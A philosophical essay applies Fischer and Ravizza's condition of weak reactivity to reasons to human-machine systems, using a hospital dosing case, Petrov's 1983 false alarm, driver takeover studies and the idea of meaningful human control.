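# Weak reactivity to reasons in systems of people, software and procedures

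## Weak reactivity in one agent and its restatement for a system

Weak reactivity to reasons is a condition in an influential theory of moral responsibility, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. A person's way of deciding meets the condition if, in at least one possible situation, that same way of deciding would have led the person to do something else because there was good enough reason to. If no reason, however strong, could have made a difference, then on this theory the person is not morally responsible for the action.

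Fischer and Ravizza had individual human beings in mind. Much of what happens to people now comes from human-machine systems, in which operators, software, devices and procedures together produce an outcome. When such a system does harm, people want to know who is responsible, and some philosophers of technology have used Fischer and Ravizza's work to address that question. Weak reactivity is hard to apply to these systems because its definition assumes one agent who has a reason, sees it and acts on it.

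### Guidance control

On the traditional view, which Fischer accepts, moral responsibility requires some knowledge of what one is doing and some control over it. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, separates two kinds of control with a pair of driving cases. In the first, the driver of a car that works properly decides to turn right, signals and turns the wheel, but could just as well have gone left. The second case runs the same way, except that the steering has a fault, unknown to the driver, that would have sent the car right if the driver had tried to go any other way. The driver never tries, so the fault has no effect.

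In both cases the driver steers the car to the right, rather than sending it there by a sneeze or a seizure. Fischer calls this guidance control. Only the driver of the sound car can also steer it elsewhere, which Fischer calls regulative control. He argues that responsibility requires only guidance control.

A critic can reply that even the driver with the faulty steering could have tried to go left. Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments answer this objection. In these, someone stands ready to interfere with a person's brain at the first sign of an inclination to choose differently. No such sign appears, so the bystander does nothing and the person decides in the ordinary way. Fischer thinks it very plausible that this person is responsible, despite having had no significant alternative. He concludes that responsibility depends on how the action actually came about. He also finds this view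 attractive for a practical reason, which is that people need not stop thinking of one another as responsible if physicists announce that the laws of nature hold with a probability of 100 per cent rather than 99.

*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) sets out the theory that an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer says that he uses "mechanism" to mean roughly "way". Ordinary practical reasoning is one mechanism, and direct electronic stimulation of the brain is another. A mechanism is the agent's own when the agent has taken responsibility for acting from it, which mostly means holding certain well-founded beliefs about oneself as the source of one's actions. Mechanisms that involve hypnosis or brainwashing are not the agent's own, even when they leave the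 person quite responsive to reasons.

Weak reactivity is part of reasons-responsiveness, the other half of the definition. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive when it is regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, and at least weakly reactive to reasons, which need not be moral.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons. Todd and Tognazzini explain it with an example in which you buy a $50 ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. If the ticket had cost $5 million and you had used the same way of deciding, you might have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy, meaning one strong enough to justify acting differently. If you would have, your way of deciding is receptive to reasons, at least in a weak sense.

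The case changes if you would have seen that $5 million was too much but would have seen no objection to $6 million. Unless something explains this, your grasp of prices looks mysterious, and Todd and Tognazzini conclude that you are not responsible even for buying the $50 ticket. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, make the same point about a football fan who counts a price of $1,000 as a reason against buying a Super Bowl ticket, but not $1,001 or $5,000. Such a fan has failed to grasp why the price mattered. Regular receptivity therefore requires more than one scenario in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and those scenarios must form an understandable pattern.

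Adding scenarios in which an agent would act differently does not establish a coherent pattern in her responses to reasons. McKenna's *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2005) repeats this warning from Fischer and Ravizza, using the example of a woman deciding whether to help an injured man. Suppose she would have refused only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song, or had smelled of garlic. She would then refuse in three scenarios instead of one, but her sense of what counts as a reason would be just as perverse. Fischer and Ravizza's test is an imaginary interview in which a sane and reasonable outsider, who understands the agent's values and beliefs, asks about a range of cases and considers whether the answers form a coherent pattern. The interview need not take place, but the agent must be disposed to give answers of the right sort.

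Reactivity is what Fischer and Ravizza call the "capacity to translate reasons into choices", and from there into behaviour. Someone might see perfectly well that $5 million is an absurd price and hand over the money anyway, in this scenario and in every other. That buyer would be receptive without being reactive. In Todd and Tognazzini's version, a mechanism counts as weakly reactive when, and only when, at least one possible scenario meets all of these conditions:

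1. sufficient reason exists to act differently;
2. a mechanism of the same kind is at work;
3. the agent recognises that reason;
4. the agent chooses to act differently, and does so, for that reason.

The first three clauses repeat what receptivity already requires, and only the fourth adds a new condition. All four hold if the buyer in the $5 million scenario sees that the price is too high and walks away for that reason. The reactivity is called "weak" because one such scenario is enough.

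The word "weak" has caused some confusion because Fischer and Ravizza use it for two different standards. Early in the book they use "weak reasons-responsiveness", a single low standard for both recognising a reason and acting on it. In the next chapter, *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) judge this too weak for responsibility and replace it with moderate reasons-responsiveness, which is stricter about recognition than about reaction. *Against Coercion* (2026), which applies the theory to large language models on their own, still treats weak reasons-responsiveness as sufficient for human and artificial agents alike, and cites a page from before the revision. A model could meet that standard and still recognise reasons as erratically as the buyer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million.

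### What the other scenarios are for

A theory about how an action actually came about can use scenarios that never happened. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, argues that these scenarios help to specify the dispositions of the actual sequence of events, but do not show that the agent had access to any of those scenarios. For example, a fragile wine glass would break if it fell, but this doesn't mean the glass can make itself fall. In the same way, the $5 million scenario describes the way of deciding that produced the $50 purchase, though the buyer had no power over what the orchestra charged.

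Cyr and Tognazzini (2024), in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, defend this reading against an objection by Yishai Cohen. In Cohen's story, people can kill by willing a death, and a victim can survive by willing the attempt to fail. Zoe travels back twenty years and wills the death of her younger self, who nullifies the attempt. There is no possible scenario in which young Zoe lets this attacker succeed, because then the attacker would never have grown up to travel back. Cohen argues that, on the theory, young Zoe's mechanism therefore cannot be responsive to reasons. Yet if the attacker is a stranger called Amy, such scenarios do exist and the mechanism counts as responsive, although nothing inside young Zoe has changed.

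Cyr and Tognazzini reply that Cohen confuses the person with the mechanism, which is the way of deciding she acts on. Young Zoe cannot let her older self succeed, but in other circumstances the same way of deciding could lead her to let herself die, for instance by letting an enemy soldier kill her when her death would save her community. Because the definition concerns the way of deciding, what is impossible for Zoe in her situation does not count against the definition.

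Another critic, Christopher Franklin, objects from the opposite side. He argues that if a responsible person's mechanism must be able to do otherwise, and people act through their mechanisms, then the person must also be able to do otherwise, an ability Fischer had rejected as a requirement. Cyr and Tognazzini reply that something can be possible for a person without the person having the ability to do it. A poor golfer, for example, might hit a hole in one without having the ability to hit one. Fischer has conceded to Franklin that responsibility requires general capacities to do otherwise, but he claims that these alternatives do not explain why anyone is responsible. On his view, what would happen in other scenarios is evidence that the actual mechanism is responsive, and it would happen because the mechanism is responsive.

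This order of explanation matters for machines because engineers can run a device through thousands of scenarios. On Cyr and Tognazzini's account, a successful run is a sign of how the device works, but how it worked on the actual occasion is what bears on responsibility.

### Why recognition needs a pattern and reaction does not

Fischer and Ravizza set a stricter standard for recognising reasons than for reacting to them because they think that only recognition can fail for some reasons and not others. A person might see that breaking a promise counts against an action and yet be unable to see that causing pain does. Recognising one reason is therefore little evidence that a person can recognise others, and only a range of cases will show whether there are blind spots. They hold that reaction is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that reacts to one incentive to do otherwise can react to any.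 Fischer and Ravizza (2000) reaffirm this view in *Replies*, in answer to a critic. Many commentators reject it, but if it is true, a single scenario in which the mechanism reacts is enough to show that it has the capacity.

The premise concerns only what a mechanism can do. Fischer (2006) adds that an agent who can react to any reason may still find it very hard to do so on a particular occasion.

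Todd and Tognazzini found a problem with receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons. They imagine a man called Tony who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but by some quirk he cannot recognise *your* pain as a reason at all. His mechanism is weakly reactive, since in at least one scenario he holds back from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her. It also seems regularly receptive, because Fischer and Ravizza allow that everyone makes some mistakes. So Tony exercises guidance control when he slaps you, although it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise.

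Fischer and Ravizza might say that Tony's pattern of recognition is too odd to count as understandable. But then Tony would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he recognises her pain. Todd and Tognazzini prefer to add a requirement that there be a scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the reason present on the actual occasion is present again, and the agent recognises it. They call this receptivity to the actual reason. This small repair to the theory leaves weak reactivity unchanged.

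### From one agent to a hospital ward

The theory reached automated systems through the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments were asking for "meaningful human control", meaning control that keeps people responsible for what a machine does. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed to count such machines as part of the decision-making mechanism through which people act, so that Fischer and Ravizza's requirements could apply to people and machines together. They adapted reasons-responsiveness into a tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. *Meaningful human control* (2021) states that condition for a "human-AI system".

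Tracking is a condition on responsiveness in general and does not address the four clauses of weak reactivity separately. An invented case shows what happens to them in a system. A hospital patient needs an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. Software reads the patient's record and proposes a dose, and a nurse confirms it on a screen. The standard dose can build up in the body if kidney function is low, so when a blood test shows low function, a written procedure requires the nurse to call the pharmacist before confirming. A pump then delivers whatever dose the nurse has confirmed. One night the system gives a patient the standard dose. Would the system have withheld that dose, given sufficient reason?

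The question makes sense even if the standard dose was exactly right that night, just as one can ask what the concertgoer would have done at $5 million although $50 was a fair price. Here is a reconstruction of the definition for such cases, which follows Todd and Tognazzini's four clauses as closely as it can. A human-machine system counts as weakly reactive when, and only when, at least one possible scenario meets all of these conditions:

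1. there is sufficient reason for the system to produce a different outcome;
2. the same kind of system operates;
3. the system recognises that reason;
4. the system produces a different outcome for that reason.

The definition requires only one scenario, and one that seems to fit is easy to find. The blood test comes back low, the software shows the result beside its proposal, the nurse calls, the pharmacist advises against the dose, and the pump stays idle. Whether this scenario meets the four clauses depends on decisions that the concertgoer example didn't require.

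"Sufficient reason for the system" could mean a reason the procedure gives the nurse or a reason based on the patient's interest. The buyer of a ticket has the reason and also pays the price, but on the ward the nurse acts and the patient bears the consequences. Low kidney function counts against the dose because of what the drug would do to the patient, while the nurse may have no view about kidneys and stop because the procedure requires it. Suppose the infection is so dangerous that this patient needs the full dose at once, whatever the state of their kidneys. The procedure still gives the nurse a reason to stop and call, but the patient's interest is in having the drug now. A scenario in which the pump stays idle then satisfies the clause only on the first reading.

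Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open which reasons and which agents count. They explicitly require only that the reasons belong to human agents, and they allow that a system may respond to the reasons of its designers, its programmers or even legislators when it does not respond to those of the operator. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the framework to AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, argues that the substance of meaningful control depends on which reasons and agents are chosen.

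The reason in this clause does not have to be moral, either. A version of the dosing system might withhold a drug only when the patient's insurer has refused to pay. If the refusal counts as a sufficient reason for the hospital, that system may be weakly reactive. The reactivity clauses alone would not exclude it, but it would still fall short of moderate reasons-responsiveness, which requires regular receptivity to reasons, some of them moral.

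**What counts as the same system?** For one person, Fischer relies on shared intuitions about clear cases. Ordinary deliberation and deliberation under a neurosurgeon's electrodes are plainly different mechanisms. A hospital has many more parts to hold fixed. A different nurse may be on shift, the software may have been updated, and the procedure may be posted but unread. Holding too much fixed, including the nurse's exhaustion and that night's missing blood test, leaves hardly any scenario in which the outcome changes, but if too little is fixed, the scenario will describe a different, better-run hospital.

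The difficulty is greater because nobody called the pharmacist on the actual night, yet the pharmacist's advice stops the dose in the scenario meant to show reactivity. If the mechanism that produced the dose consisted of the software's proposal, the nurse's confirmation and the pump, then the scenario adds someone who played no part in it, much as Frankfurt's bystander plays no part unless the person wavers. Fischer counts the bystander's interference as a different mechanism, and by that standard the call to the pharmacist would not be evidence about the mechanism that produced the dose.

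One fair reply is that the bystander interferes with a person's reasoning from outside, whereas the hospital's own procedure prescribes the call. Described as "dosing under the hospital's procedure", the process is the same on both nights and takes a longer route on one of them. This reply seems right for a ward where nurses do make the call when the result is low. It is much less convincing for a ward where the staff have stopped following the written rule, because the procedure there can't be counted as part of how doses actually come about.

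**Where does recognition happen?** The concertgoer sees the price, so recognition happens in one person. In the dosing system, a laboratory machine prints a number, the software compares it with a threshold, and the nurse reads a warning. The comparison may be too simple to count as recognising a reason. If it does count, the software may recognise something that the nurse never reads. If only people can recognise reasons, an unread warning does not count as recognition.

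The closest parallel is the argument in Hess (2014), *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, that certain corporations act from reasons-responsive mechanisms of their own. Hess adds in a note that if an employee notices the company is doing environmental damage but takes no outward action, the company has not discovered the damage, even though the employee has. She also allows that a company can correct its behaviour without any member intending or noticing the change, as information accumulates in its files and members respond bit by bit. Applied to the ward, this suggests that the system has not recognised a problem when a nurse is privately uneasy, until that unease shows up in what somebody does, writes down or passes on. It also suggests that it may be a mistake to look for one place where recognition happens.

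Tony has a counterpart here. Suppose the software's table of drugs that need a lower dose when the kidneys are weak is missing one antibiotic, and the nurse relies on the software's warning to know when to call. The system would recognise low kidney function as a reason against the standard dose of every drug in the table, and it would reliably withhold those doses. Its pattern of recognition would be easy to understand, and it would clearly be reactive to reasons. But it would fail to recognise the same reason against the standard dose of the missing antibiotic, which is the reason that mattered to the patient who received it. Todd and Tognazzini's extra requirement is more useful for systems like this than for cases like Tony's, because gaps of this kind are common in software and people like Tony are rare.

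**Whose different action counts?** Todd and Tognazzini's last clause requires the agent to choose and then act. The restatement requires only a different outcome, since it is hard to say what a choice by the whole dosing system would be. Different parts of the system could still respond to the reason. The software might propose half the dose, and the nurse might type the standard dose back in out of habit. Part of the system has then responded to the reason, but the patient receives the same dose as before. Or the software might propose the standard dose as usual, and the nurse might remember the blood test and refuse to confirm it. The outcome then changes even though the software has not responded to the reason. The different outcome must also come about *for that reason*, so a pump that jams by chance does not count.

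How to count these cases depends on who or what acts when the ward gives a dose. If the nurse acts, using the software and the pump as tools, the scenario has to include a nurse who sees the reason and holds back because of it. If the whole arrangement acts by delivering the drug, the pump need only stay idle because of the patient's kidneys, whichever part made the difference. If the hospital is the agent, a single withheld dose may be the wrong thing to look at, because an organisation can also do otherwise by changing the procedure.

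## The view that a human acts through the system

The simplest answer to who acts when the ward gives a dose is that a person does. The nurse uses the software and the pump to give the drug, much as a driver uses the steering to turn a car. On this view, a human-machine system does otherwise only when some human does otherwise through it.

The best argument for the view starts from the last clause of the definition, which requires a different outcome *for that reason*. A pump can stop when a patient's kidneys are weak, but it doesn't treat the harm to the patient as a reason to stop. Someone has to count that harm against the dose, and defenders of the view hold that only people do this. They can also point out that the theory is meant to settle who is responsible. If a machine could satisfy the condition with no person involved, a system might satisfy it even though nobody was responsible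 for what the system did.

The nurse's refusal to confirm a dose therefore counts as reacting to a reason, while a software fault that happens to freeze the pump does not, because nobody held back. Software that automatically halves the dose whenever a blood test shows weak kidneys is a harder case. A strict version of the view would exclude it, since nobody does anything different that night, but this implausibly implies that a hospital makes its system less reactive by automating a good safeguard. A more plausible version also counts the pharmacist, who acted on the reason in advance by setting the threshold.

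### Machines as part of a person's way of deciding

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue for treating the software as part of how a person acts. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists deny that a person's mind is confined to the brain. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, for example, argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of the memory of a forgetful man who relies on it. If a person's thinking can extend into a notebook, the mechanism behind their action might extend into a machine.

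This shows that a mechanism could include a machine, but not that every machine a person starts belongs to that person's mechanism. The man with the notebook reads it and trusts its contents, while a military commander may have little idea how a weapon classifies its targets.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deal with this partly through a second requirement, which they call tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly blame them for its effects. This adapts Fischer and Ravizza's demand that a mechanism be the agent's own. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, and much the same is true of a commander who knowingly relies on a weapon.

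The machine must also respond to the right feature of the world. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. Dosing software could go wrong in the same way if it lowered doses for old patients, who often have weak kidneys, but gave the full dose to a young patient whose kidneys were failing. The pharmacist lowers a dose because the patient's kidneys are weak, and that reason would not be guiding the software even when an old patient got the right dose.

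### Machines under supervision

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, also places responsibility with humans, but without making machines part of anyone's mind. Nyholm accepts that a self-driving car is a modest kind of agent, because it pursues goals using sensor information and follows traffic rules, under the authority of people who can stop it or change its software. Nyholm denies that it is a responsible agent, because it can't discuss the reasons for and against its actions or take responsibility for them. The first ground is weaker now that language models can argue about almost anything, but that ability doesn't affect the second.

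Nyholm then asks who started the activity. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. A child who rakes leaves because the parent said to, with the parent checking the work, is acting together with the parent, even if the child does all the raking. A car taking someone to the grocery store is like the child raking leaves. Also, the one who does most of the work is not necessarily the one responsible. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun.

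This supports a weaker claim than the view requires. If the car is an agent, it can brake for a cyclist while the passenger is asleep, and then the car has done otherwise but no human has. Nyholm gives good reasons to hold humans responsible for such a car, but anyone who thinks only humans do otherwise has to treat the car as an instrument rather than a partner.

Nyholm also leaves open *which* human is responsible. The owner of a car chooses the destination, while the company that updates the software determines how the car gets there. Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands how it works. These questions can have different answers. On the ward, the nurse can stop the pump, but the firm that wrote the software probably understands the pump better.

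### Stanislav Petrov

A nurse who calls the pharmacist is following the hospital's procedure. The best-known case of a person overruling an automated warning is harder, because it is unclear whether that person, Stanislav Petrov, followed the procedure he was given. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov, the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received the signals, judged the alarm false, and no missiles came. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

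Petrov doubted the alert partly because he thought nobody would start a war with just five missiles. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he added that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checking, which he found suspiciously clean, and that other operators watching the American missile forces had registered nothing. He was never certain that the alert was false, and thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50.

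Accounts differ on what Petrov's procedures required. According to the BBC, his job was to register launches and report them, and dismissing the alert breached his instructions. He recalled that the protocol tied the decision to the computer readouts. But he also said that the decision rested with the duty officer, and that he did phone army headquarters, to report a malfunction. Forden and colleagues say his centre's job was to validate satellite warnings before they went on to the main early-warning command centre. His superiors later reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook, not for dismissing the alert.

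Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, warns that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are available and most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. On that evidence, the most likely reading is that judging alarms was part of Petrov's job and that he departed from a rule about how to judge them.

Whether the system reacted or Petrov departed from it depends on what the mechanism consisted of. If it consisted of satellites, computers and an officer who judged what they reported, the system reacted when Petrov did. If the officer's role was only to pass on whatever the computers rated as reliable, Petrov departed from the mechanism, and his judgement is no evidence that this mechanism could react to anything.

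Those who think a human acts through the system can easily say that Petrov was the one who reacted, but on their view reactivity depends on who is on shift. Petrov believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm, because they were professional soldiers trained to obey orders. If he was right, a system with the same equipment and rules could react to a reason one night and fail to react the next. A defender can reply that the theory concerns the way of deciding that was actually used, which that night was Petrov's. This is a fair answer about Petrov's responsibility, but it would not tell a general whether the warning system could be relied on to respond to reasons.

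The evidence shows only that Petrov changed his centre's assessment of the alarm, although in the popular story he prevented a nuclear war. Podvig explains that Soviet planners had rejected launching missiles on a warning alone. A validated alarm could have led the country's leaders to issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, several people above him could still have reacted to a reason.

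### Reacting in time

Petrov had minutes to think, but a person supervising a car may have only seconds. This difference matters for the view because someone who reacts too late to change the outcome has not done otherwise through the system.

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments in which an automated car hands control back to its driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a warning or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 90 metres in that mean time. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and five used a real car.

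Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over, and drivers who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Slow responses are therefore weak evidence that drivers can't respond quickly. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

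In a more recent review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) are less confident that a quick response is enough. They stress that some drivers need much longer than average. Researchers have often allowed seven seconds between the warning and the point where the automation reaches its limit, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. In a 2024 experiment covered by the review, Wu and colleagues tested allowances of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Average takeover times ranged from 2.07 to 3.47 seconds, yet the recommended allowance was 15 seconds.

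Across the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended allowance exceeded the take-over time by six seconds on average. The gap arises because take-over time ends when the driver first deliberately moves the wheel or the brake, and the driver still has to avoid the obstacle after that. A longer allowance isn't always better, since drivers may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm. Responses may be faster on real roads than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from an earlier report on 1,143 take-overs in four manufacturers' vehicles.

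Suppose a car always gives one second's warning before it hands over control. Its driver may see a barrier, recognise the reason to turn and start turning the wheel for that reason, but the car will still hit the barrier. If the one-second warning is part of the system that has to stay fixed across scenarios, the car hits the barrier in every scenario in which the driver waits for the warning. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, say that in such a sudden handover the human was never in control and becomes a scapegoat for bad design. Nyholm holds that the person in the car is responsible when supervising and willing to take over if necessary. That is plausible only if the person could take over soon enough to make a difference. With seven seconds' warning many drivers could, and weak reactivity requires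 only one scenario in which the driver does.

### When a device supplies the reaction

Sometimes the device makes up for a failure in the person. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement "akrasia", as when the concertgoer sees that $5 million is an absurd price and pays it anyway. Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, presents a counterexample to Fischer and Ravizza in which someone acts intentionally from a mechanism that is suitably responsive to reasons, and has taken responsibility for that mechanism. Ovenden argues that the person intuitively does not guide the action, so taking responsibility for a responsive mechanism is not enough for guidance control.

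Similarly, a nurse on the ward might know that she tends to confirm doses out of habit when she is tired, even after reading a warning. She might therefore ask for a lock that disables the confirm button after a low kidney result until she has called the pharmacist. If she then reads such a result one night, sees that it counts against the dose and presses the button anyway, the lock keeps the pump from starting.

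If the lock is part of the nurse's own decision-making mechanism, that mechanism has recognised a reason and reacted to it. She chose the lock, understands it and accepts that others may hold her responsible for what it does. Yet she still tried to give the drug. Ovenden's conclusion suggests that her ownership of the lock doesn't settle whether she herself withheld the dose.

Ovenden assumes that having guidance control over an action means actually guiding it. Fischer and Ravizza's defenders could reject this by treating "guidance control" as a technical term that means only what its definition says. That reply would be odd from someone who thinks that humans act through systems, since on that view the person is supposed to be the one acting. A better answer is that the nurse acted when she asked for the lock, much as someone who sets an alarm clock arranges to wake up. This seems right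 for a nurse who foresaw her own lapse, but it is less convincing if the hospital fitted the lock to every screen and she never thought about it.

### Outcomes that no single person could change

The main difficulty for the view is that some outcomes would have been the same whatever any one person had chosen. Suppose that when a nurse refuses to confirm a dose, the software returns it to a queue and the next free nurse confirms it. Every nurse on the ward might respond well to reasons, and any of them might have refused that night. But a single refusal would only have delayed the drug by a few minutes. The patient would have been spared the dose only if several nurses had refused, and then no single person's way of deciding would account for the difference.

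Military decisions often have this structure. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war, and conclude that there is no single moral decision maker. Knowledge can also be divided among people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which nobody meets the tracing condition, which they think arguably leaves a gap in responsibility. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

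The best reply is to look for an earlier choice. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish control exercised before a moral problem arises from control exercised during it. They argue that a guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits a ship, because people made that decision before launching it. Likewise, somebody wrote the rule that sends refused doses back to the queue. If that person had seen the danger and written a different rule, one refusal would have been enough. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots have a duty to check beforehand that their aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible.

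This reply is convincing where one person chose the rule and could have foreseen the harm. But as van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge, people who decide early know less about the situation in which their decision will take effect. The person who wrote the queue rule never saw this patient's blood test, and could only have responded to the general risk that some patient would be harmed. The reply also weakens as machines do more of the interpreting. A torpedo carries out a decision about a particular target, whereas an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat may be making part of the decision itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit there is no sharp boundary between the two cases.

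The queue rule may not even have an author. It could have resulted from a supplier's default setting, a change made by the ward and a later software update, each harmless without the others. In that case, a defender of the view must accept that nobody acted through the system when it gave the dose, even if the same software and staff reliably withheld doses from other patients. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept this, since they offer their conditions as requirements for design. A ward where nobody is in a position to understand what the queue does would not meet those conditions.

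## The view that the whole system's output is the action

Suppose a ward withholds the doses it should, but only because its default settings, software checks and habits happen to work well together. If only humans do otherwise through a system, nobody on this ward does otherwise. On a more permissive view, the combined behaviour of operators, machines and interfaces must change when the reasons change, and any of them may make the change.

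This view easily accounts for automated safeguards. If the software halves a dose because of a blood test, the system has reacted, and there is no need to trace the reaction to the pharmacist who set the threshold. A nurse's refusal to give the dose also counts as the system's reaction, but a lower dose set by the software does not count if the nurse overrides it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come closest to stating the view. In their account, the behaviour of "the human operators, and the complex system, including interfaces that support decision-making" should vary with human moral reasons. They also argue that a machine can be part of a person's way of deciding, but one can reject that argument and still accept their condition on the system's behaviour.

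### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons relevant to the situation. This applies however many layers of software and equipment lie between a person and the final effect. They call this condition tracking and do not consider it sufficient for control.

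They took the word from Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to distinguish knowledge from a justified belief that happens to be true. Their example is a television viewer who watches Roger Federer play Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final, goes to make coffee, and comes back to see Federer serving for the match. The viewer switches off, convinced that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and Federer wins, so the viewer's belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

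On Nozick's account, a person knows something when four conditions hold:

1. it is true;
2. the person believes it;
3. if it were not true, the person would not believe it;
4. if it were true, the person would believe it.

The viewer fails the third condition because they would have kept the same belief even if Federer had lost after the rain. Beliefs that meet the last two conditions follow the truth, much as a thermometer follows the temperature.

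Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the last two conditions to a military commander who relies on a machine to find out whether there are children at a target. The machine should not report children if there were none, and should report them if there were. Both conditionals hold the method fixed, so they concern what this machine would report, not a better one.

A machine could pass this test and attack anyway, so the system must also follow the commander's reasons. Suppose the figures at the target are young men carrying explosives, whom the commander could in principle regard as a legitimate target. The commander's reasons have changed, and the system's behaviour should change with them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this double requirement dual tracking. A system fails to follow human reasons if it detects the children and fires anyway, and it fails to follow the facts if it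 never detects them, in which case the commander's good intentions don't protect them.

Tracking the right things also means not responding to the wrong ones. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out in *Meaningful human control* that the mercury in a thermometer does not move when only the humidity changes. They add that someone who always takes a new job just because it pays more is tracking money, even if the work happens to be interesting.

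### Tracking compared with weak reactivity

Weak reactivity requires one possible scenario in which the same kind of system does otherwise for a sufficient reason. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* summarizes tracking in one conditional: a system tracks a reason exactly when it would behave differently if the reason were different.

"If the reason were different, it would" is a much stronger requirement than "there is a scenario in which it would". Philosophers usually judge a conditional of this kind by the situations most like the actual one in which the "if" part holds. If only one pharmacist on the ward ever acts on a low kidney result, and she works one night a month, there is a possible scenario in which the ward withholds the dose, so the ward may well be weakly reactive. But on most nights the ward would not withhold the dose if the result came back low, so on those nights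 it does not track the reason.

Tracking also rules out false alarms, which weak reactivity doesn't. A ward whose software blocked half of all doses for no reason could still be weakly reactive, as long as there was one scenario in which the ward withheld a dose because of the patient's kidneys.

Part of this extra strictness comes from how Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise Fischer and Ravizza, before they bring in Nozick. They describe a way of deciding that recognises strong reasons and acts on them "in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances". Fischer and Ravizza require such a range only for recognising reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require it for acting on them. The change is legitimate because they set out to expand the original theory, but a reader who knew the theory only from this summary would not realise how little it originally required for acting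 on reasons.

How broad the range must be depends on the use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a threshold of reliability, so software that works with probabilities can qualify, and they expect more of some machines than of others. A robot that looks after patients should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. In practice, tracking therefore comes in degrees, although each conditional is either true or false.

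Weak reactivity also differs from tracking in that it requires a *sufficient* reason, moral or not, whereas tracking requires human moral reasons and doesn't say they must be sufficient. Taken literally, tracking is too strict, because it requires behaviour to change whenever those reasons do. If a patient's kidney function fell from bad to worse, the reason against the standard dose would be different, but the ward should still withhold the dose. The condition is sensible only if "different" means different enough to call for different behaviour, which reintroduces the requirement of a sufficient reason.

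Tracking demands less on one point, because its conditionals contain nothing that matches the words "for that reason". Suppose that an abnormal kidney result always arrives in a format that crashes the software in the pump. The pump then stops whenever a patient's kidneys are weak and runs whenever they are healthy. Its behaviour follows the relevant reason perfectly, but only because of a programming error. A defender could reply that the full condition refers to a system being *responsive* to reasons, which suggests more than matching them. The example of the machine that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs gives no ground for excluding the pump, because that machine's fault was that it followed the wrong feature, and the pump follows the right one.

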